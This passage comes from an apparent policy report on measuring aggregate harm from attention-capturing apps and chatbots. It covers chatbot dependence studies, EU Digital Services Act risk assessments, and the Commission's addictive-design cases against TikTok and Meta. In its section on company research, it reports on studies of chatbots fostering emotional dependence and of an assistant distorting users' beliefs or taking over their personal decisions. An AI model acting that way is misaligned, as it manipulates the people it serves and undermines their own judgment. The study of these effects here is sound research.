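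The 31% depends on the model, whereas the experiment itself found a 16% reduction. The model also implies that limits should reduce use more as habits fade, but their effect shrank slightly, perhaps because people became less motivated to use them. But the calculation also assumes that the limits removed every self-control problem, which would make the estimate too low, since most people could postpone a limit when they reached it. In survey answers, about 57% of people said they used their phones too much, and those people would have liked to cut their use by 34% on average. That comes to about a fifth of phone use across the whole sample, which is between the other two figures.

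The researchers estimate the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $19 billion a year across 240 million American social media users. They caution that they don't know how the effects would build up over a longer period. They also left out people's influence on each other, so the true total would be larger if one person's scrolling encourages their friends to scroll.

Brookings (2026) cites the result alongside K.G.M. v. Meta, a March 2026 decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But the 31% estimate of unwanted use covers six apps together, including web browsers, so it doesn't measure how much any one company causes. The experiment also predates ChatGPT. Researchers could repeat it with chatbots, offering limits on all of them at once.

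### What the companies' own records show

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used language models to check more than 3 million voice conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and requests for emotional support. No person read the conversations. The study compared randomly chosen voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone who was among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

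The most detailed analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. For most of the signs, most of these users showed the sign in less than 1% of their conversations or never. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this small group.

The researchers checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples. They also surveyed 4,076 people and could compare the answers of about 400 with the classifiers' results. People who called ChatGPT a friend showed more of the emotional signs, which suggests the classifiers detect something real but doesn't show how often they are wrong. Because the study concentrated on the heaviest voice users, it can't show how common emotional use is among all ChatGPT users.

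The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), was a four-week trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

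People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less social at the end of the trial, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot longer for comfort. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

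The trial also illustrates why time is a poor proxy for harm. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. Yet among people who spent similar amounts of time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent. This comparison is not fully randomized, because the voice affected how long people talked. The researchers also counted only time on the accounts they provided, although 35% of participants already used other assistants, such as Gemini or Claude, more than a few times a week.

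Anthropic has studied a broader kind of dependence, in which people hand over their judgment to a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, which lets researchers study conversations without seeing them. One model screens out irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary technical work, and a stronger model rates the rest. Software then summarizes the relevant behaviour, groups similar summaries and describes each group for the researchers.

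The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions, for instance by writing all their romantic messages. They rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. The last two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

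Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings from users than the average conversation, so a company can't rely on customer satisfaction to detect these risks. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A chatbot popular with programmers would have a lower overall rate than one popular with lonely people, even if both responded in the same way.

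The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who called every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that had a moderate or severe risk or showed other warning signs, such as strong attachment to Claude. The rates are therefore accurate enough to show roughly how rare severe cases are, but not to detect a small change from one year to the next.

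### How a low rate becomes a large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If the rate had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown these possible signs.

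Because this behaviour is so rare, small classification errors can greatly change the count. Suppose that only 0.05% of users, about 450,000 people, are attached. A classifier that finds them all but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will report 0.15%. A classifier that misses half of the real cases and wrongly flags no one will also report 0.15% if the true number is 2.7 million. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, so their agreement doesn't validate the 0.15%.

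The count also depends on whether researchers count messages, conversations or users. The same OpenAI analysis found signs of attachment in 0.03% of messages, a fifth of the rate for users. Sharma and colleagues, who counted conversations, calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. They couldn't link conversations by the same person, so the 76,000 could involve that many people or far fewer who each had several. The calculation also applies Claude's rate to a chatbot that may have different users.

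Even an accurate count of attached users wouldn't show how many people a chatbot had made worse off. Some of those users would have been just as isolated without it, and some may have been glad of the company. The count also wouldn't show whether dependence builds up across products, which researchers can only learn by following the same people from one product to another.

### Following the person instead of the product

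A screen-time log, like the one in the self-control experiment, covers every app on a phone but misses use on other devices. It typically records only which app is open, so it counts a chatbot in a web browser as browsing and can't separate an AI feature from the rest of its app. In a screenshot panel, volunteers let software save an image of their screen every few seconds. Researchers can then see AI features inside other apps, but they may also see bank details and private messages from friends.

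Browser extensions can record or block particular websites, but they often stop working when a site changes its layout. *Social-Annotate* (2026) presents an extension for collecting social media data, with an AI agent that repairs the extension when this happens. People can also download their own history from a company and donate it to researchers. A donated history can cover all of a person's devices, but researchers need a separate file from each company.

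*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* combined several of these methods. Participants, all regular ChatGPT users, installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI assistants, so they couldn't switch to another chatbot in that browser. The treatment group gave up AI for two weeks and the control group for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the treatment group, and two weeks after the experiment the difference was 0.16 SD. Surveying the same people repeatedly made it possible to detect such small differences. The study found no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

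Company records would probably have missed this effect. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the treatment group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. If asking a chatbot for a recipe replaces a call to a parent, a classifier for emotional attachment won't flag the conversation. A time log wouldn't have helped much either, because the effect on loneliness didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had been using AI. It was larger, however, for those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

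The tracking still had gaps. The extension checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for activity on any device, but the researchers wouldn't have known if someone opened Gemini on a phone unless that person told them. Two weeks after the experiment, the treatment group reported using AI less than the control group did. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, there was no detectable difference between the groups. People may have misjudged their own use or cut back on other assistants, or the sample may have been too small to show a real difference.

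Every method that relies on volunteers also has a selection problem. The deactivation study's researchers screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants, who had to use Chrome and be willing to give up AI for the payment offered. These requirements probably excluded many of the most dependent users, who are the people such a study most needs. In the self-control experiment, about 3.3 million people saw the advertisement, 26,101 clicked on it, 5,320 installed the tracking app and completed the first survey, and 1,933 remained in the final analysis. Company records avoid this bias because they include people who never signed up for a study.

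Consent is also difficult to obtain, because a participant can agree to share a chat history but can't consent on behalf of other people it describes, such as a sister going through a divorce. Researchers can protect privacy by collecting less. Allcott and colleagues' app did not record what people viewed, and in the deactivation study's follow-up, researchers asked only for usage figures, such as the number of messages and the time spent. But these figures don't show whether someone spent an hour debugging code or seeking comfort.

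Advertising companies can already collect some of this information across products. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 25 general-purpose chatbots and found that more than 70% of their traffic to known trackers went to four companies. Google and Meta each received requests containing details of conversations from eight of the chatbots. The two companies may therefore know more than any researcher about which chatbots some people use and what they discuss there, although those people never agreed to take part in a study.

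## Risk assessments that large platforms write under the EU Digital Services Act

Most of the records that could reveal attention capture belong to the companies that profit from it. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest online services to look for harm in their own products every year and publish a version of their findings. In practice, each company assesses its own services one at a time, although the law's term for what they must look for, "systemic risk", suggests aggregate harm.

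### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duty applies to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires their providers to assess four categories of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
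- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, harm to public health or minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Attention capture fits the last category. Recital 83, one of the introductory passages that explain how to read the law, mentions interface design that may encourage behavioural addictions. Homogenization doesn't clearly fit any category, although the second includes media pluralism. Companies that sell hiring software usually have no duty under Article 34, because they don't run a platform with 45 million users.

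Providers must consider how their algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data affect each risk. They must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service and differences between regions and languages. They repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 35 then requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. A provider might redesign its interface or change how it recommends videos. It sends its report to the Commission and a national regulator, and later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information. Regulators may therefore have seen figures that outside reviewers have not.

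Isola points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* that the law lists categories of systemic risk but doesn't define the term, so companies have had to decide for themselves what to count and how to score it.

### From inherent risk to residual risk

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) describes a method similar to ordinary corporate risk management. Google wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, and applied them to Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. The risks it considered include behavioural addiction in minors.

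For each statement, Google estimates the inherent risk, which is how severe the harm could be and how likely it would be if the company did nothing to prevent it. Google then reviews its controls, such as product features and policies, and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those controls in place.

In a hypothetical assessment of addictive use, with invented scores, a team rates the harm 4 out of 5 for severity and 4 out of 5 for likelihood. It multiplies these to get an inherent risk of 16, which it calls high. Its controls are break reminders, bedtime prompts, and switching autoplay off for children. The team decides that these reduce the likelihood to 2, so the residual risk is 8, or medium. The entire improvement depends on the team's opinion that the controls halve the likelihood.

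Nobody can observe the inherent risk directly. Google acknowledges that it doesn't reflect the actual risk, because its services launch with safeguards already in place. The residual score is an informed guess unless a company measures what its controls achieve, which it could do by withholding a reminder from randomly chosen users and comparing their use with everyone else's.

The scores also depend on which other risks a company lists. Among risks to minors on Search, Google rated children reaching services or content meant for older people as the highest inherent risk, above addiction. That ranking is reasonable for a search engine, but other companies divide up the risks differently.

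| Company | How it divided the risks in 2025 | Where excessive use appears |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 42 risk statements | Among the risks to minors' rights |
| TikTok | 12 risks in 4 groups | Under a separate risk, "online engagement" |
| Meta | 8 risk areas and 22 "problem areas" | No separate entry |

Meta says that harm to well-being can arise in every problem area, so it counts such harm when it scores the severity of other risks. But many of those areas concern a type of content or conduct, such as bullying or the sale of restricted goods, and someone who loses four hours a day to harmless cooking videos may not fit any of them. Isola found no dedicated analysis of engagement-driven design in Meta's reports and no specific measures against compulsive use.

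TikTok has changed its approach more. Its 2023 report listed ten risks, none of which explicitly covered excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened an investigation, TikTok added online well-being to the list. By 2025 the report had a separate heading for online engagement, although the measures against excessive use had barely changed. They included a daily screen-time limit, which was set to 60 minutes by default for minors and was still optional for adults.

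### Do the controls work?

TikTok's 2025 report contains few figures that would help answer this. According to the report, 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out particular keywords or hashtags by March 2025. That is less than 6% of TikTok's EU users, since the DSA's duty applies only to services with at least 45 million users there. The figure doesn't show whether the filters helped the people who used them.

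*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the published assessments with internal documents released in US lawsuits. According to one of TikTok's documents, a tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on the app. Managers approved new screen-time tools on the condition that the tools reduced use by no more than about 5%, which is 12 minutes for a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on TikTok. When TikTok tested the tools, minors' use fell by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends.

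If these results are typical, the residual risk of extended use is nearly as high as the inherent risk. The average could include a few teenagers who cut their use by hours, but those who need the most help may be the least likely to use a voluntary tool. Chapman and Steinberg found that often fewer than 2% of minors adopted TikTok's and Meta's safety tools. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break.

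The documents come mostly from the plaintiffs' filings, and the companies say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. Many of the statistics are undated, and some cover only US users. The paper reports that 10 million users, presumably American minors, spent more than six hours a day on TikTok, but the figure probably covers all ages worldwide. TikTok's document puts six hours at the 99th percentile, so 10 million people would be the top 1% of about a billion users.

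Even an accurate measure of time saved on TikTok could overstate the benefit to the user. In the experiment with self-imposed time limits, more than half of the time people saved on six apps went to other apps on the same phone. At that rate, spending 12 fewer minutes on TikTok would reduce a teenager's phone use by only about 5 minutes.

The documents at least show that companies can produce better evidence than they publish. TikTok tracked use by age group and time of day, and ran experiments on its own tools. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) describes similar internal research at Snap and YouTube on users and product design.

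### The Board's report on 25 services

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, to work with the Commission each year on a report about the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks across services. For its second report, dated 1 July 2026, the Board used published assessments from 23 platforms and 2 search engines, along with audits and outside research (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). It also received submissions from 33 organisations.

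Reading the assessments together shows that compulsive use is a concern beyond social media. Shein, the clothing marketplace, identified a risk that unlimited scrolling could encourage people to spend time and money compulsively. Zalando, another clothing retailer, described a feedback loop in which more use produces more personal recommendations, and XVideos listed compulsive viewing of pornography. Researchers measuring a person's total exposure could use the report to decide which services to include.

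The Board collects descriptions of risk, and "recurrent" only means that the same risk keeps appearing in them. If fifteen services report a risk of compulsive use, a reader learns that the problem is widespread among services, but not how many people use any of them compulsively or how many have a problem only because they use several.

Some civil-society groups told the European Board for Digital Services that design features can be harmless in isolation but harmful together. For example, autoplay starts another video, an endless feed removes the natural place to stop, and a notification brings the user back an hour later. The Board similarly writes that risk factors should be considered in combination as well as individually. Both statements bear on aggregate harm, but they concern features and systems within a single service, even though the notification in the example could just as easily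 come from another company's app.

The other passage comes from TikTok's assessment, which the Board quotes. TikTok describes "concentrated content", meaning material that may be harmless if seen occasionally but could become a problem if seen repeatedly. It spaces out videos on some subjects, including borderline extreme dieting, so that users don't see them one after another. This is an unusually clear admission that a series of acceptable videos can do harm. But TikTok can space out only the videos in its own feed. A teenager who sees three dieting videos a day on each of four apps will still see twelve a day.

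In its report, the Board distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has happened, and it doesn't assess which risks have materialised. It names no measure as best practice, or even good practice, because it considers the law to be at an early stage. It also warns that a measure may be popular because it is cheap, and that companies' use of screen-time tools doesn't prove the tools work. The report contains no evidence that would show a regulator that one control is better than another.

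### Can a duty on each service find harm spread over many?

TikTok's staff described six hours a day on the app as "objective harmful usage". If a teenager instead spends two hours each on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, each company will see only two hours. Whether a company has to consider time spent on the other two platforms depends on how one reads Article 34.

The Digital Services Act requires each assessment to be specific to the provider's service, and the risks to stem from that service's design, functioning or use. On a narrow reading, if a teenager spends four hours on other apps and then two on the provider's, the provider is not responsible for the first four. But an app's effect also depends on what its users do for the rest of the day. If the last two hours keep the teenager awake, using that app does cause harm, and its provider could have foreseen it. Under Recital 90, providers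 should base their assessments on the best available information and scientific insights, which would include research on how many apps people use.

The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, but it is hard to apply. Each company could argue that the other two caused the harm, and none could disprove this from its own records. Doing so would require a survey or a panel of volunteers that covered people's use of all three.

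The assessments can also miss small effects, because Article 34 refers to *serious* consequences for a person's well-being. In the earlier example, ten products each lower average well-being by 0.005 SD, which is far from serious for an average user. All ten companies could honestly report a low risk, even though the products together would push many people below the clinical threshold.

Counting the people affected instead of looking at the average effect would help. One product would push about 52,000 people per 100 million below the threshold, and under Recital 79 providers could consider whether a harm affects a large number of people. The largest platforms are also among the few organisations that could detect such an effect. The trial in that example needs about 1.26 million participants, less than 3% of the users of a service with 45 million. Getting that many people to answer questions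 about their well-being would still be difficult.

The 45-million-user threshold leaves another gap, because ten companion chatbots with 5 million EU users each could together reach 50 million people without any provider having to write an assessment. According to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, from Poland's communications regulator UKE, the Commission reviewed the threshold in November 2025 and found it well suited to a changing market. That may be right for services that are dangerous because of their own size, but the threshold was not meant to cover the combined effect of many small services.

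Coverage is less of a problem for social media, since the Board's 25 services already include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and X, but there is no total across services. The companies use different categories and scales, so "medium" ratings from two services can't be added together, and even a shared scale wouldn't show whether the same people were at risk on both. An evaluator would need figures in a common unit, such as minutes per person per day by age group, and some way to link users across services or estimate their overlap.

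Some of this work could start within a single company. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and Google runs Search and YouTube, but each company assesses its services separately. Meta could estimate how many teenagers spend more than four hours a day on its two platforms combined. It might have to use volunteers or aggregated data, because the EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest companies combine personal data across their services.

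The DSA also gives companies and regulators a way to act together. Article 35 lists cooperation between providers as a possible mitigation. Under Article 45, the Commission can invite providers to draw up a code of conduct with specific commitments and regular reporting when a significant systemic risk concerns several very large services. Codes already exist for disinformation and illegal hate speech, and some platforms told the Board that they share data to detect coordinated fake accounts. A code on excessive use could in principle include a shared measure of time spent, but the Board's report mentions no such code.

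A more ambitious idea predates the first assessments. Agence Europe reported in July 2023 that the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, had recommended borrowing financial regulators' understanding of systemic risk. CERRE wanted companies to think of a system as a set of connected major and minor players. This view is useful in finance because every bank can look sound while they all hold the same risky assets. Applied to attention, the approach would mean starting with a person's whole day and then estimating how much each service contributes, whereas the published assessments start with the service.

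### Will later rounds be better?

Reviewers have mostly criticised what each company says about itself, rather than the lack of a combined total across companies. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that in the first round, every platform and auditor took its own approach and there were few specific metrics. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) studied how three rounds of assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube dealt with fundamental rights. TikTok, for example, rated its residual risk in this area as "Medium" without explaining why.

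In *From First to Second Iteration*, the European civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD examined how platforms assess risks to civic discourse and elections. They concluded that in the second round, platforms had consolidated their first assessments without learning much from them. They asked platforms to publish indicators that would let outsiders check whether the measures work. They also fear that enforcement has so far rewarded paperwork over redesign.

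The Board has faced similar criticism. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a critique published by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, Watolla (2026) considers the Board's first report largely a compilation of descriptions. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, calls the second report a structured and evidence-based overview in *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026). The second report is better organised, with separate sections on measures for social media, marketplaces, pornographic platforms and search engines. But the Board still doesn't assess which risks materialised or which measures work, so Watolla's description largely applies to the second report too.

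The main defence of the system is that it is young. The Board has published only two reports, and it expects later ones to draw on enforcement decisions and on research that uses platforms' data. The Board can also include a risk that platforms have left out if several independent experts corroborate it, so researchers who found harm spread over many services could take their evidence to the Board. TikTok's new category for online engagement shows that assessments can change within two years, though that change came only after an investigation.

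The missing metrics could well become available in time, since the Commission can demand them and the US documents show that companies have many of the relevant figures. A total across services is less likely, because the law doesn't require any provider to produce one. The Board could commission a study of people's combined use, but more rounds of separate self-assessments would only give it better figures for each service.

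*Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) raises the broader concern that the DSA asks companies to protect values that are vague and open to dispute, such as civic discourse and well-being. How much scrolling is too much depends partly on what people think a good life is. Under the present system, a company that earns more when people scroll for longer gives the first answer. A common metric would make that answer easier to check, but someone would still have to decide how much is too much.

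### Systemic risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" differently from the Digital Services Act. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their harm to things like public health, safety or society as a whole.

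The DSA's duties depend on how many people use a service, while the AI Act's depend mainly on how capable a model is. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026) discusses the two laws as part of a wider European approach to regulating technology through risk management.

The AI Act has one advantage for finding aggregate harm, because its definition of systemic risk covers risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model to the products that other companies build with it. If fifty hiring tools all relied on one advanced model that misjudged people with career gaps, the model's developer would be better placed to notice than any single vendor.

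That advantage disappears when similar mistakes come from different developers' models, since each developer assesses only its own. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities also fits some aggregate harms badly. A small model can suggest the same essay topic to a million students as easily as an advanced one can. If its developer used too little computing power to trigger the presumption, that developer would probably have no duty under these rules to look for the effect.

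## Investigations, audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, the Commission can investigate a very large service, an independent auditor must examine it every year, and outside researchers can request its data. These checks can correct a company's account of its own risks, but they also cover only one service at a time.

### The addictive-design cases

In 2026 the Commission preliminarily found, in three cases, that the design of TikTok's and Meta's apps breached the DSA. The companies can read the Commission's file and reply in writing before it makes a final decision. Only a final decision can establish a breach and lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. All three cases were still at the preliminary stage in early December 2026.

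| | TikTok, 6 February | Facebook and Instagram, 10 July | TikTok's "For You" feed, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission objects to | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalized recommendations | The same four features | Repeated recommendation of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image |
| What it wants changed | Disable features such as infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks (including at night), adapt the recommendations | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations less geared to engagement | Base recommendations on what users say they want, not on signals such as viewing time |

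In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) reports an EU spokesperson's claim that TikTok is by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds.

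The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes much the same case against Meta, arguing that teenagers can easily dismiss the screen-time tools Meta turns on for them and that parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill.

In both cases the Commission drew on the company's risk assessments, internal data and answers to formal questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioural addiction. It has therefore seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But its press releases don't give figures for how much any feature increases use or any safeguard reduces it. The TikTok documents released in US lawsuits support the Commission's view of screen-time tools, since in TikTok's own tests the tools reduced minors' use only slightly.

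TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*).

### Videos that are harmless one at a time

The November case comes closest to aggregate harm. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes a briefing in which officials said they had deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such clip may do no harm, but they argued that hundreds in succession can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. Testing videos individually would not find this problem, but one company can address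 it because all the videos come through its feed.

The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare for the tests, but outsiders therefore can't judge how closely the tests resembled ordinary use. The sample could have been 20 videos shown to each of 1,000 viewers or 2,000 shown to each of ten, and results from ten viewers would be little evidence of how common these sequences are.

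The result also needs to be compared with a baseline of randomly chosen videos. If 5% of TikTok videos were about sadness, a person who watched 200 at random would see about ten on that topic. Only the harm from videos beyond that number can be attributed to personalized recommendations. Outside research is consistent with the Commission's tests. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that two Amnesty International studies found that the feed could draw children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

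TikTok had already identified the risk and uses "dispersion" models to space out such videos, but the Commission considers the models ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains why TikTok's published assessment can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok rates all its "online engagement" risks together, including long hours, repeated content and comparing oneself with others. It rates the inherent risk "Medium-High" and the residual risk "Medium". To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure its effect.

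TikTok also doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. If its software allowed at most one dieting video in every five, a user would never see two in a row, but someone who watched 200 videos a day could still see 40. An assessor would therefore have to measure the total over a day or a week as well as the longest unbroken run.

TikTok may have better evidence than it has published. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal review. According to the report, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing this group with everyone else could show whether the changes worked. But one member of the group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but his case shows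 the ethical problem with testing a safeguard by withholding it, especially from minors whom the company already suspects are at risk. A company could reduce this problem by running shorter trials on adults, or by comparing two safeguards instead of leaving some users with none.

### Does the Commission have to prove harm?

For most purposes, the Commission doesn't have to prove that a service caused harm. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company can break the law by failing to examine a foreseeable risk properly, even if nobody has yet come to harm. To show a breach of Article 35, the Commission needs evidence that the company's safeguards were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. This could be evidence that teenagers dismiss a reminder and carry on scrolling, without proof that the scrolling made them depressed.

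The size of the harm matters more for the remedy. Turning off infinite scroll for every adult in the EU is a much larger intervention than rewriting a risk assessment, and a court would have to consider whether it was proportionate. The small average effects in the deactivation experiments would be relevant, as would the evidence that some groups suffer more than average.

In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan argues that the cases have a weak legal basis. The DSA neither defines addictive design nor mentions infinite scroll or autoplay. Article 35 lets the Commission publish guidelines on reducing particular risks, but it hasn't published any on addictive design. Companies could argue that they couldn't have known in advance that the law required them to turn these features off.

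This objection is stronger for adults than for children. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28, which separately requires platforms to protect minors. The guidelines advise platforms to turn off autoplay for minors by default and not to expose them to endless scrolling. For adults, they only encourage platforms to do the same. The objection is also weaker against the charge of inadequate assessment, because Article 34 explicitly requires providers to consider how their recommendation systems affect each risk. A court could therefore agree that TikTok assessed the risk badly and still reject the redesign the Commission wants.

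Morgan also discusses a 2025 judgment in which the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt the measurable criteria used in financial regulation. The judgment still allows platforms to be studied as a connected system, as CERRE recommended, but it weakens the argument that the law already requires this.

The Commission could take a long time to reach final decisions. In an earlier DSA case against X, it took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, it would decide the first TikTok case in July 2027, the Meta case in December 2027 and the "For You" case in April 2028, and appeals could add years. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could face a fine as early as 2027.

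The companies could also settle by offering binding commitments, as TikTok did in December 2025 to close a case about advertising transparency, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. A settlement could change the apps sooner, but the Commission might then never publish its full evidence, and researchers would learn less about which features cause the harm.

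The effect of any redesign also depends on what other apps do. If TikTok alone had to remove infinite scroll, some users would probably move to an app that kept it, much as people who set themselves time limits moved to other apps. A rule for all platforms would give those users fewer alternatives. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop every platform from choosing content for children solely on the basis of engagement. If companies changed their designs at different times, researchers with data on people's total use could measure how much time users moved between apps.

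### Auditors hired by the platforms

Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts, so an auditor who is too critical may lose a client.

The Digital Services Act limits auditors' conflicts of interest. An auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a company for more than ten years in a row. The firm also can't have advised the company on the matters being examined in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months after it. Auditors still need to please the companies that hire them, and having a regulator assign auditors would remove that need. The company has to give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions.

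Auditors check whether the company has met its DSA duties, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and kept any commitments it has made under codes of conduct. They give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they must recommend improvements. The company then has a month to set out how it will make them or explain why it won't.

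The Commission's rules for audits, adopted in 2023, require auditors to examine how a company identified its risks and whether its measures are effective. But auditors review the company's assessment and don't have to produce their own estimate of those risks. Companies must also give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor who relies heavily on those benchmarks may find a company compliant even though its benchmarks were too low.

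If an app is supposed to show a reminder after an hour of scrolling, an auditor can easily check that the reminder appears on time. Checking whether it reduces scrolling is harder because it requires experimental results or a good comparison group. Neither check would show whether users who closed the app opened another one instead, since the company's records end when the user leaves.

Auditors took different approaches in the first round, so a positive opinion on one service may not mean the same as a positive opinion on another. An audit also doesn't guarantee that the Commission will accept an assessment. TikTok and Meta had both gone through annual audits before the Commission found their assessments inadequate.

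An accounting firm that audits several platforms might notice a problem they share. But each audit concerns one provider, and the auditor has to keep what it learns confidential. It can't, for example, combine one client's records of teenagers' night-time use with another's.

### Data for outside researchers

Researchers don't depend on the company for fees, and Article 40 gives them two ways to get data. They can request publicly accessible data, such as public posts and view counts, directly from the platform. To get non-public data, such as the results of internal experiments, they must first become "vetted researchers".

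To get data from a company, researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU headquarters, or to the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

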